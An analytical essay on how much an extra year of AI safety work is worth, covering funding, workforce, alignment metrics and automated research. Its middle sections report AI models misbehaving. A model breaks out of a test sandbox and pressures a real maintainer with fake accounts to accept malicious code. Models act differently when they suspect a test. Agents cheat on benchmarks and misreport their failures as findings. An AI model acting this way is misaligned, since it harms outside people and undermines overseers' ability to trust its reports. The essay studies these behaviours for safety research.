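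Stan points out that this makes independent scrutiny of AI companies depend on the companies' share prices. It also means that the funding available in an extra year depends on what caused the delay. If transformative AI came later because investors had lost faith in AI, safety researchers would have more time but probably less funding.

### From money to research

Funders now approve large grants quickly. Coefficient Giving confirmed the $160 million six weeks after its first conversation with Resolution. It approved $10 million for a new institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety within 12 days of first discussing it. Hiring takes longer. McAleese's table lists 10 people at Redwood Research in 2025, and its new grant is about $35 million a year, or $3.5 million per person. Some of the money will pay for computing power, but Redwood will still have to grow a lot to use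 the grant well.

Coefficient Giving says one reason to fund organisations early is that they need calendar time to expand, hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. The foundation has the same problem, and says a shortage of staff time is the main thing stopping it from doing more.

*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that organisations are now scarcer than money or trainees. The field has many courses and fellowships but few ways to start a new group, and a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens. The new fund replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, which has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. That is less than half of what Redwood alone will receive over two years. Small grants make it easier to try starting a group, though they can't produce good founders by themselves.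 About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded an active AI safety start-up, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*.

New recruits also take time to train. Applications for the autumn 2026 cohort of MATS closed on 7 June, and the programme ran from 28 September to 4 December. Strong fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which normally starts about two weeks later and accepts roughly 80% of applicants, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Someone who applied in June 2026 and took the extension would finish between June and December 2027, 12 to 18 months after applying. So if people learned today that they had an extra year and decided to retrain because of it, many would still be in training when the year ended. Fellows do research while they learn, and MATS counts more than 215 publications in four years. But most of the work in an extra year would come from people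 already in the field or on their way in.

Training also takes experienced researchers' time. MATS had about four fellows for each mentor in 2022 and now has nearly one mentor for each fellow. Its roughly 100 mentors equal a sixth of McAleese's estimate of the technical workforce, although each gives only part of their time. MATS also offers each fellow in its winter 2027 cohort $24,000 of computing power, more than the $19,200 stipend.

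The next year or two is unusually useful for building the field because funders have committed more money than organisations can quickly turn into research. Extra time would let those organisations hire and train the people needed to use the money. If transformative AI arrived in 2027, much of what was committed in 2026 would never fund any work.

### Safety staff and capabilities staff

One reader of McAleese's analysis compared its 21% annual growth rate for safety researchers with growth in capabilities staff, the people who make AI more powerful, which the reader estimated at 30–40% a year. The reader cited OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000, a more than threefold increase in staff at Anthropic and DeepMind, and a doubling in the number of machine learning papers roughly every two years. The estimate is rough because company headcounts include salespeople and lawyers,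 and OpenAI's headcount grew by nearly 80% a year. If the estimate is right, the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher falls by 7–14% a year.

How much that matters depends on the kind of safety work. Finding a training method that reliably makes models honest takes the same effort however many people are building models elsewhere. Progress on problems like this depends on the absolute size of the safety field and its cumulative effort. Additional capabilities staff do harm by making transformative AI arrive sooner, but an estimate of an extra year's value already takes that earlier arrival as given.

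Other safety work grows with the industry, because somebody has to test each new model, check each company's safety claims and investigate each incident. If capabilities staff produce 35% more to check each year and the number of checkers grows only 21%, each checker has about 12% more to do. An extra year then adds checkers but also adds to the backlog, unless developers stop advancing capabilities during that year. AI tools can take over some of the checking, so headcount alone overstates the problem.

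Some readers also argued about how large the field needs to be. One listed earlier projects that had needed only a few thousand people: about 2,000 researchers for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, 3,000 for the Human Genome Project, and 2,000 engineers and scientists for the ITER fusion experiment. These figures came from ChatGPT with web search, so they are rough. Another answered that having too few people on AI safety would be much worse than having too many. The comparison also makes AI safety look easier than it is, because the genome researchers knew what they had to sequence, whereas alignment researchers still disagree about what a solution would look like. Even by this standard, the field is small. Growing at 21% a year, a technical workforce of 604 would take more than eight years to reach 3,000, or almost five if it were really twice that size.

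### What one more year adds

If McAleese's technical count was complete and has grown by 16% a year, there would be about 700 technical staff in late 2026. If the count missed half the field and growth has been 26%, there would be about 1,500. With annual growth of 18% to 30%, there would be between 590 and 650 non-technical staff. The total would be about 1,300 to 2,200 FTEs. An extra year starting now would add at least that many person-years of work, and by its end the field would have about 220 to 590 more people.

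These growth rates predate the jump in funding. If the new money raised growth to 50% a year, the field would gain roughly 650 to 1,100 people instead. MATS's expansion makes some acceleration plausible, but the shortage of mentors, managers and founders makes 50% hard to sustain.

A cautious estimate is that one more year would add $1 billion in safety funding, assuming only Coefficient Giving maintains its 2026 level. If all the funders in the table did the same and 5% of Berger's $40 billion went to safety, the total would be nearly $4 billion. Neither figure includes what AI companies spend on their own teams. At the 2025 rate of about $500,000 in philanthropic funding per FTE, $1–4 billion would pay for 2,000 to 8,000 people. At the upper end, the field would run out of people to hire long before it spent all the money.

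## Measuring the progress of alignment research

How much an extra year of safety work lowers the risk depends on what researchers achieve in that year, and there is no agreed way to measure progress in alignment. People have estimated what share of the problem has been solved, compared the behavior of successive AI models, and tracked scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests run on many models. None of these approaches yet measures how much a year of research reduces the risk.

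### The share of the problem solved

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be. Its marks run from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to impossible. P versus NP is an open question in computer science about whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. In 2026, a writer who has followed alignment since 2009 tried to put person-years on this scale and work out where alignment belongs on it.

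The effort figures are rough estimates from AI models, which the writer mostly asked to scale up McAleese's headcounts to include people who spend only part of their time on safety. Claude produced ranges such as 5,300 to 8,700 person-years, while one range from ChatGPT was 12,000 to 26,000, and the writer couldn't find a clear reason for the difference. The writer took the lowest and highest results and added some research on how neural networks learn, which gave a range of 3,600 to 27,000 person-years since 2001, with a geometric mean of about 10,000. The bottom of that range is probably too low, because Claude estimated 5,000 to 7,500 under McAleese's stricter definition, and a wider definition should give a larger number.

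The historical figures also came from Claude. Steam engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, including work on safety valves, boiler inspection and thermodynamics. Rocketry up to the end of Apollo took 3.3 to 3.7 million person-years. This covers all rocket engineering, because the writer saw no good way to separate the safety work. Mathematicians have spent 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P versus NP, and the writer guessed that a solution would take 6,000 to 60,000 in total.

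Dividing the effort on alignment so far by each of these totals gives very different answers:

| If alignment needs as much work as | 3,600 person-years done | 10,000 done | 27,000 done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety (15,000–30,000) | 12–24% | 33–67% | 90% or more |
| P versus NP (6,000–60,000) | 6–60% | 17% or more | 45% or more |
| Rocketry through Apollo (3.3–3.7 million) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7–0.8% |

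Switching the comparison from steam engines to the Apollo program changes the answer by a factor of more than a hundred, while uncertainty about past effort changes it by a factor of less than eight.

To choose between them, the writer compared how mature each field was after a similar amount of work. Steam safety reached 3,600 person-years around 1870, when engineers had good safety valves and the first two laws of thermodynamics but still had most of the detailed work to do. Rocketry reached 27,000 around 1954, four years before NASA started, when most informed people thought a Moon landing was decades away. The writer thought alignment was less advanced than steam safety was in 1870 but more advanced than rocketry was in 1954, and guessed that researchers are 10–20% done. Since they have put in 10,000 person-years, that implies a total of 50,000 to 100,000. The percentage is a judgement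 about how mature alignment looks, and the person-years only help to rule out the extremes.

Solving P versus NP may require an idea that very few people are equipped to find. If alignment is similar, most alignment work so far may have contributed nothing. The writer doubts this, arguing that safety in most fields comes from adding one layer of precautions after another.

One reader made the more basic objection that alignment may not allow trial and error. When a boiler or a rocket blew up, engineers could build a better one. If there is no second chance after the first serious failure of a superhuman AI system, the amount of work that went into boilers and rockets is a poor guide to how much alignment will need.

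The writer expects superintelligence in perhaps 5 to 20 years, wants alignment solved within about five in case superintelligence comes early, and thinks researchers are very unlikely to be ready. The writer proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, buying more time. A rough calculation supports this concern. If progress is proportional to cumulative effort, going from 10–20% solved to fully solved would take another four to nine times all the effort so far. With effort growing at 21% a year, that would take 8 to 12 years. Doubling the growth rate to 42% would cut this to about 6 to 8 years. After five years at the slower rate, researchers would have solved between a quarter and a half of the problem, and a sixth year would add another 5 to 11 percentage points.

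Solving a given percentage of the alignment problem may not reduce risk by the same percentage. Solving half of it could remove half the risk, or none if the unsolved half is the part that matters.

Some of the progress was also luck. The writer's estimate of the chance of doom has at least halved over the years, in large part because the industry ended up building large language models. People used to worry that nobody could write human values into a formula, or that an AI system would use concepts too alien for people to follow. Both worries have shrunk because language models learn human values and concepts from their training text, though whether those values guide a model's behavior is a separate question. Safety researchers didn't cause this change, and there is no reason to expect another year to bring similar luck.

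### Behaviour across model generations

Tests of behaviour are closer to the risk itself because they record what a model does when it has a chance to cause harm. Developers can also repeat them on each new model. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that when a developer calls a model safer than its predecessor, the developer means that the model scored better on tests that somebody built.

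One of these scores improved greatly in 2026. Anthropic puts its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and records how often they use credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, did so in 39% of scenarios. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

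Scores fell twelvefold from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, in five months. At that rate they would fall more than 400-fold in a year, and nobody thinks the risk from AI is falling that fast. The large fall may show mainly that Mythos 5 was unusually bad, since Claude Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, scored 3.3%, almost the same as Mythos 5.2. The test also covers only one known kind of misbehaviour, and a developer can train a model out of a specific habit without changing how it acts in situations the training didn't cover.

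Mythos 5 shows that a model can score well on an alignment assessment and still misbehave seriously in another test. At its launch, Anthropic reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). The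 attempt did no real-world harm.

The two results are compatible because they came from different tests under different conditions. But anyone who had used the launch assessment to estimate the change in risk since Opus 4.8 would have concluded that there was almost none.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why the model had acted this way. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently. The paper recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation.

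Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models are better at recognising tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### Models that recognise a test

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested evaluation awareness. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic acknowledges this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when UK AISI tested a pre-release version, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

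A score from such a test mixes two kinds of case. If a is the share of cases in which suspicion of a test affects what the model does, then

measured rate = a × (rate when suspicion affects it) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

The rate in unaffected cases matters for ordinary use, but the test measures only the overall rate. If 96% of cases are affected, a measured rate of 3.1% is compatible with any rate from 0 to 78% in the unaffected cases, so Mythos 5.2 might be no better than Mythos 5, which had a rate of 39%.

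That is the most pessimistic reading, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic's documentation. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews transcripts of safety audits, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how much awareness of being tested shaped the model's behavior. A score of 6 or more requires a link to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

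If a is 43%, the rate in the unaffected cases is at most 5.4%, and most of the improvement since Mythos 5 is real. However, neither percentage comes from the sandbox test, and a deliberately weakened sandbox might look more suspicious than most tests. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often awareness occurs but gives little or no estimate of how much it changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

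A small experiment gives some reason for worry. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line to the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% of attempts to 7%, but cheating by Fable 5.1 only fell from 57% to 53%. Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos with stricter safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

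On a wider set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, and the next-best model, Opus 5.5, about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also exploited a flaw in an ordinary coding benchmark that wasn't designed as a trap, and peralice's impression was that it lies and takes advantage of weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it is correct, much of the apparent improvement in honesty comes from the model getting better at spotting traps.

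OpenAI found nearly the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in real use, on long tasks where an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its score substantially, in one direction if the stated objective was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. The models that most often guessed wrong about the purpose of a test had some of the largest gaps between test and real use. Test scores can therefore understate a model's safety as well as overstate it.

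Models' awareness of being tested is changing from one generation to the next, so a change in the score could come from better training, better guessing about what is a test, or both. A constant bias wouldn't matter much for measuring progress, because if every model behaved twice as well in tests as in use, the ratio between one generation and the next would still be right. UK AISI also finds that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Tests in late 2027 may be harder to interpret than today's, even if the scores look better.

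### Safety benchmarks and general capability

An older problem with safety scores is that they can rise simply because models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) developed a way to check for this. It collected the scores of 26 chat models, from half a billion parameters up to the largest open models of the time, on 12 tests of general ability in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. It then put the scores on a common scale and found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' scores, and each model's value on it served as its capability score.

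The researchers then calculated, for each safety benchmark,

capabilities correlation = correlation across models (capability score, safety score)

using Spearman's method, which compares how the two scores rank the models. A figure near 100% means that the safety benchmark puts the models in almost the same order as a test of general ability would. A negative figure means that more capable models score worse on safety.

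The paper gives two figures for comparison: an average correlation of 67.5% between tests of general ability, and a correlation of 81.5% between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, the two American college entrance exams. MT-Bench, which uses AI judges to rate conversations and which people treated as a measure of alignment at the time, had a correlation of 78.7% with general ability. It was therefore more closely linked to general ability than the typical test of general ability was. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two answers, had a correlation of 62.1%. The two benchmarks' correlations with the amount of computing power used in training were almost identical to these, at 79.8% and 61.5%. A company could train a bigger model, get a higher alignment score and present the result as safety research, which the paper calls safetywashing.

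If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, people are safer, even if that improvement is highly correlated with capability. But an improvement that comes automatically with capability will be there when transformative AI arrives, whether in 2030 or 2031, so an extra year adds nothing to it. Only the improvement that safety work produces beyond what capability brings counts as a benefit of having more time.

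To separate the effect of safety research from that of capability, researchers would need to compare models of different ability released at the same time. Suppose a safety score rises from 60 to 80 in a year, and that among models released in the same month, one that is a year's progress ahead in capability scores 15 points higher. Capability would then explain 15 of the 20 points, leaving about 5 for a year of safety research. This split is rough, since developers of the strongest models may also put more effort into safety, and some of the 5 points could come from changes in the test.

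Ren and colleagues recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. Nobody seems to have repeated their full analysis on the agents of 2026, which differ a lot from the chatbots they studied. Tests now also check whether an agent takes credentials it shouldn't have, which is a more direct measure of safety than whether people like its answers. The results don't simply follow capability. Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model that Anthropic and UK AISI tested, according to XenoSpectrum, but a more capable successor then scored much better in the sandbox.

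However, evaluation awareness could make safety scores track capability again. Awareness has grown as models have become more capable, as cheema notes, so a stronger model might get a better safety score because it is better at recognising the test. That improvement may disappear when the model goes into use. A low correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark is good, as the 2024 paper points out.

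### What the experts conclude

Because these measurements are so hard to interpret, overall assessments of progress still depend on judgement. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* collects several such assessments from researchers who know the evidence well.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is hopeful because models have improved gradually, which lets developers improve their safeguards along with them. His colleague Evan Hubinger sees a similar advantage in "model organisms", small controlled cases of misalignment that researchers create on purpose to test remedies. The two differ more in tone than in what they think researchers have shown, and both think the hardest part is still to come. Leike describes present work as alignment "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. For Hubinger, the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people,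 and nobody has yet seen how well current methods handle that.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research, is more optimistic than either and left a job in AI safety because more speculative alignment work seemed pointless. Garriga-Alonso argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and recover, since no single new model will gain a decisive advantage, and that they can use today's fairly capable and well-behaved models to monitor the next generation. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees that such methods have worked better than expected, but thinks many will break down once models are far beyond human ability. They disagree about whether success with one generation carries over to the next when the next is much smarter than its supervisors, a question that no test on current models can settle directly.

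The largest change of mind came from David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, who cut an estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Dalrymple had found current models more aligned than anticipated. This suggests that the problem had always been easier than it looked, not that a year's work had reduced the risk by about 40 percentage points. The new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment, so if it is right, all future alignment research together can lower the chance of extinction by at most 8 percentage points, however many extra years there are.

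Greenblatt thinks existential risk from misalignment depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it, and that international coordination and serious investment could bring it down to 7%. On that view, the value of an extra year depends mostly on how much effort people make during it.

Verdicts on individual models are even less useful for calculating a rate of progress. Anthropic rated the risk of dangerous high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that the risk "remains" low, but complained that such ratings are ultimately a matter of "vibes". The risk could halve or double while the rating stayed at "low". Outside checks are also limited. When METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, it had only that internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication (Jurkovic,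 Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

### From a measure to a yearly rate

To turn behaviour scores into a yearly rate of progress, researchers would first need results that don't depend on whether a model detects that it is being tested. The most promising source is data from real use. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun tracking the gap between models' behaviour in tests and in production. Several years of such data, adjusted for capability, would show whether models are becoming better behaved.

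They would then need to know how everyday misbehaviour relates to catastrophe. An agent that takes a password to finish a task faster is very different from one that seizes power, and training that stops the first may not stop the second. They would also need to know how many tasks people give agents. If agents misbehave a tenth as often per task but do ten times as many tasks, the number of incidents stays the same.

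Catastrophic behaviour should also be very rare, and rare events are hard to measure. In UK AISI's exercise, 9 of 43 runs were bad, which is compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 35%. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million runs, testers need about three million runs without one. Stuart Russell, the AI researcher and textbook author, thinks companies must make their systems "millions of times safer" to reach the levels of risk that people accept from nuclear reactors, and behaviour tests alone can't confirm an improvement that large.

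Another approach measures the difficulty of alignment in years instead of test scores. Researchers would forecast how long people would take to build aligned AGI if they refused to build any AGI until they were more than 95% confident in it. That forecast would convert quite directly into the value of an extra year. Suppose transformative AI is five years away, and there is an 8% chance that alignment takes between five and six years. An extra year then has an 8% chance of allowing alignment to be finished in time. If unfinished alignment leads to catastrophe one time in five and finished alignment never does, the extra year reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1.6 percentage points. Asking the same researchers every year would also show whether the remaining time was shrinking by more or less than a year annually. No regular survey seems to do this, and the answers would probably be very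 far apart, since Garriga-Alonso is nearly satisfied and Hubinger is waiting to see how any method copes with superhuman systems.

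## Why years close to transformative AI may count for more

Two arguments are commonly given for why a year close to transformative AI lowers the risk more than a year today. The first is that researchers will by then be able to study the transformative systems themselves, or very similar ones. The second is that those systems will be able to do research, so more research will get done each year.

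Both arguments depend on which systems exist during the extra time, so they support pausing just before transformative AI over slowing down throughout. Suppose transformative AI is five years away and progress slows evenly, so that it takes six. Researchers then get only about ten extra weeks with the systems from the final year's worth of progress. A one-year pause just before transformative AI would give them an extra year with those systems.

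### Bostrom's phases

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models safety research as speeding up once AGI exists. Phase 1 lasts from now until AGI is technically ready to deploy. Researchers can study weaker systems and develop theory, but they don't know the final system's design, so Bostrom expects only moderate progress. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between having AGI and releasing it widely. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at the start of this phase, because researchers can run the real system under controlled conditions, look for the ways it fails, and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Progress then slows as they run out of easy problems.

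| Phase | Length | Share of remaining risk removed per year | Share removed over the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: before AGI | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% | 23% or 41% if it lasts five years |
| 2a: very fast | 0.3 years | 70% | 30% |
| 2b: fast | 1 year | 25% | 25% |
| 2c: moderate | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 23% or 41% |
| 2d: very slow | no end | 2% | |

Phases 2a and 2b together remove 48% of the remaining risk in 1.3 years. Phase 1 removes 5% a year, so it would take almost 13 years to do the same. If the risk is 20% when AGI becomes available, the first year of a pause lowers it by 8.6 percentage points, the second by 1.3 and the third by 0.5. So most of the extra value of late time comes from the first year of the pause.

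Bostrom then worked out how long a pause would be best for people alive today, weighing the fall in AI risk against the deaths from other causes while everyone waits. These are some of the results with 5% a year in Phases 1 and 2c:

| Time until AGI | Best pause if the initial risk is 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
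| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | No pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

The best pause often lasts 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which Phases 2a, 2b and 2c end. It usually lasts until progress drops to a slower rate, so its length mostly reflects how long Bostrom assumed each phase would be.

In a second set of results, the decision-maker can also shorten Phase 1. If AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20% or 50%, the best plan is to skip Phase 1 and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch then comes 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed, or 8.7 years before if AGI is ten years away. Hurrying stops being worthwhile when the risk is high enough. With AGI five years away and an initial risk of 80%, the best launch date is still 2.2 years after AGI would normally arrive. Bostrom sums up the advice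 as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though nobody could actually skip Phase 1, since its length depends largely on how hard AGI is to build.

The best plan in Bostrom's model is riskier than a slower alternative. With AGI five years away and an initial risk of 20%, skipping Phase 1 and pausing for 1.3 years leaves a risk of 10.5% at launch. Going through Phase 1 at the normal speed and pausing for 9.4 months leaves 9.4%. The first plan ranks higher because it launches four and a half years sooner, which saves people who would otherwise die waiting.

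Comparing two plans with the same launch date shows how late time affects safety alone. If developers spend all five years before launch on Phase 1, the risk falls from 20% to 15.5%. If they reach AGI after 3.7 years and pause for the other 1.3, the risk falls to 8.6%, almost 7 percentage points lower.

However, Bostrom assumed the speeds of all these phases rather than measuring them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a recommendation not to fixate on the specific numbers. If Phase 2a removed risk at 20% a year and Phase 2b at 10%, the two together would remove 16% of the remaining risk instead of 48%. Phase 1 removes 13% in the same time at the higher of Bostrom's two speeds, so late years would have almost no advantage.

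A pause also gives developers time to find out how dangerous their system is. Bostrom added safety tests to the model, with a new test each time research had cut the risk by another 20%. In one scenario, the tests lengthened the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowered the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, good results let developers launch about two years sooner, at a slightly higher risk. The benefit depends on accurate test results, which are harder to get when AI systems recognise that they are being tested.

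### What AI researchers have achieved

There is better evidence for the second argument, that AI systems will do much of the research. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents an open alignment problem. The task is to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, much as people may one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. Progress on it has a clear score:

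performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

A score of 0 means that the strong student does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means that it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, perhaps seven times as many as the two people, but cost only $18,000, or about $22 an hour.

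The methods didn't always work elsewhere. The best one also did well on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked on mathematics and failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training setup, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they adapted it badly. The agents also cheated in ways the researchers hadn't predicted. For example, they changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn which answer was correct.

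*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested the approach on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, tested it and tried again. They closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure, and the fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents with ideas from human researchers didn't improve the results.

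On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced researchers. These averages exaggerate the agents' lead, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, according to Anthropic.

Anthropic also tried using one model to align a stronger one, which is closer to what developers might do during a late pause. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Anthropic didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning, and some failures are too rare or too new to have benchmarks. Even so, a year with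 systems like this would leave time for dozens of such projects in sequence and many more in parallel.

### Where the models fall short

AI does much worse when it has to run a whole research project. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor. Sol achieved at most 15% of the published technique's gains once the researchers allowed for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until luck produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated how original the results were. The researchers had to check everything by hand, which removes much of the benefit of cheap labour. However, the test covered only one paper, and Owen and Bye expect rapid improvement.

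Epoch AI, which ran that test, also measures how well models do its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that require judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

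Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that a second round in November included newer models, but none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan to have AI systems check each other's research.

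These weaknesses may not last until transformative AI arrives. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best public model gained 17 points from one version to the next. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks and are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

### Work that is hard to check

The successes so far have come on problems with a numerical measure of success. Much of alignment research has no such measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about whether the result is good. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

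Research that makes AI more capable involves fewer of these tasks. A capabilities researcher can train a model, run a benchmark and see whether the score rises. An alignment researcher can't release a dangerous system to see whether it causes harm, so they have to judge its safety from indirect evidence. Their errors of judgement are also harder to correct, because developers may release a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

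Using AI agents can make these errors harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model being tested see what the test is for.

Copies of the same agent also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence. Suppose five checks each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the checks are independent, all five miss it once in 100,000 cases. If they share a flaw that makes them fail together 2% of the time, all five miss it at least 2,000 times as often.

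Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects AI to take over experiments well before conceptual work, such as deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. Running experiments requires much the same skills as research on AI capabilities, whereas conceptual work has no reliable signal of progress. Wen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own agents, and think the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

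The part of the work that AI can't speed up limits how much a late year is worth. If a share h of the work is hard to check and AI makes the rest s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If half the work is hard to check and AI does the other half 20 times faster, research overall goes only 1.9 times faster. Even a thousandfold speed-up on the easy half wouldn't quite double the overall pace. But if AI also made the hard half twice as fast, research would go 3.6 times faster. Help with judgement is therefore worth much more than even faster experiments.

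### What has to happen early

In Bostrom's model, developers get the same windfall however little they have prepared. In practice, they would need trained researchers, good tests and a secure place to run the system from the first day of a pause, and someone with the authority to keep the pause going. A newcomer who applies to a programme such as MATS may need 12 to 18 months to finish training, and Phases 2a and 2b together last less than 16 months. Training therefore can't wait until the pause begins, and neither can theoretical work that has to be done in sequence.

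If skipping Phase 1 halved the yearly rates in Phases 2a and 2b, a 1.3-year pause would reduce a 20% risk to 15.4% instead of 10.5%. Five ordinary years of Phase 1 with no pause would also reduce it to about 15.4%. Early work can also make late work faster. Cotton-Barratt argues that the prospect of cheap experiments makes it more urgent to decide what they should measure, because agents that optimise a poor measure could leave AI systems less aligned than before.

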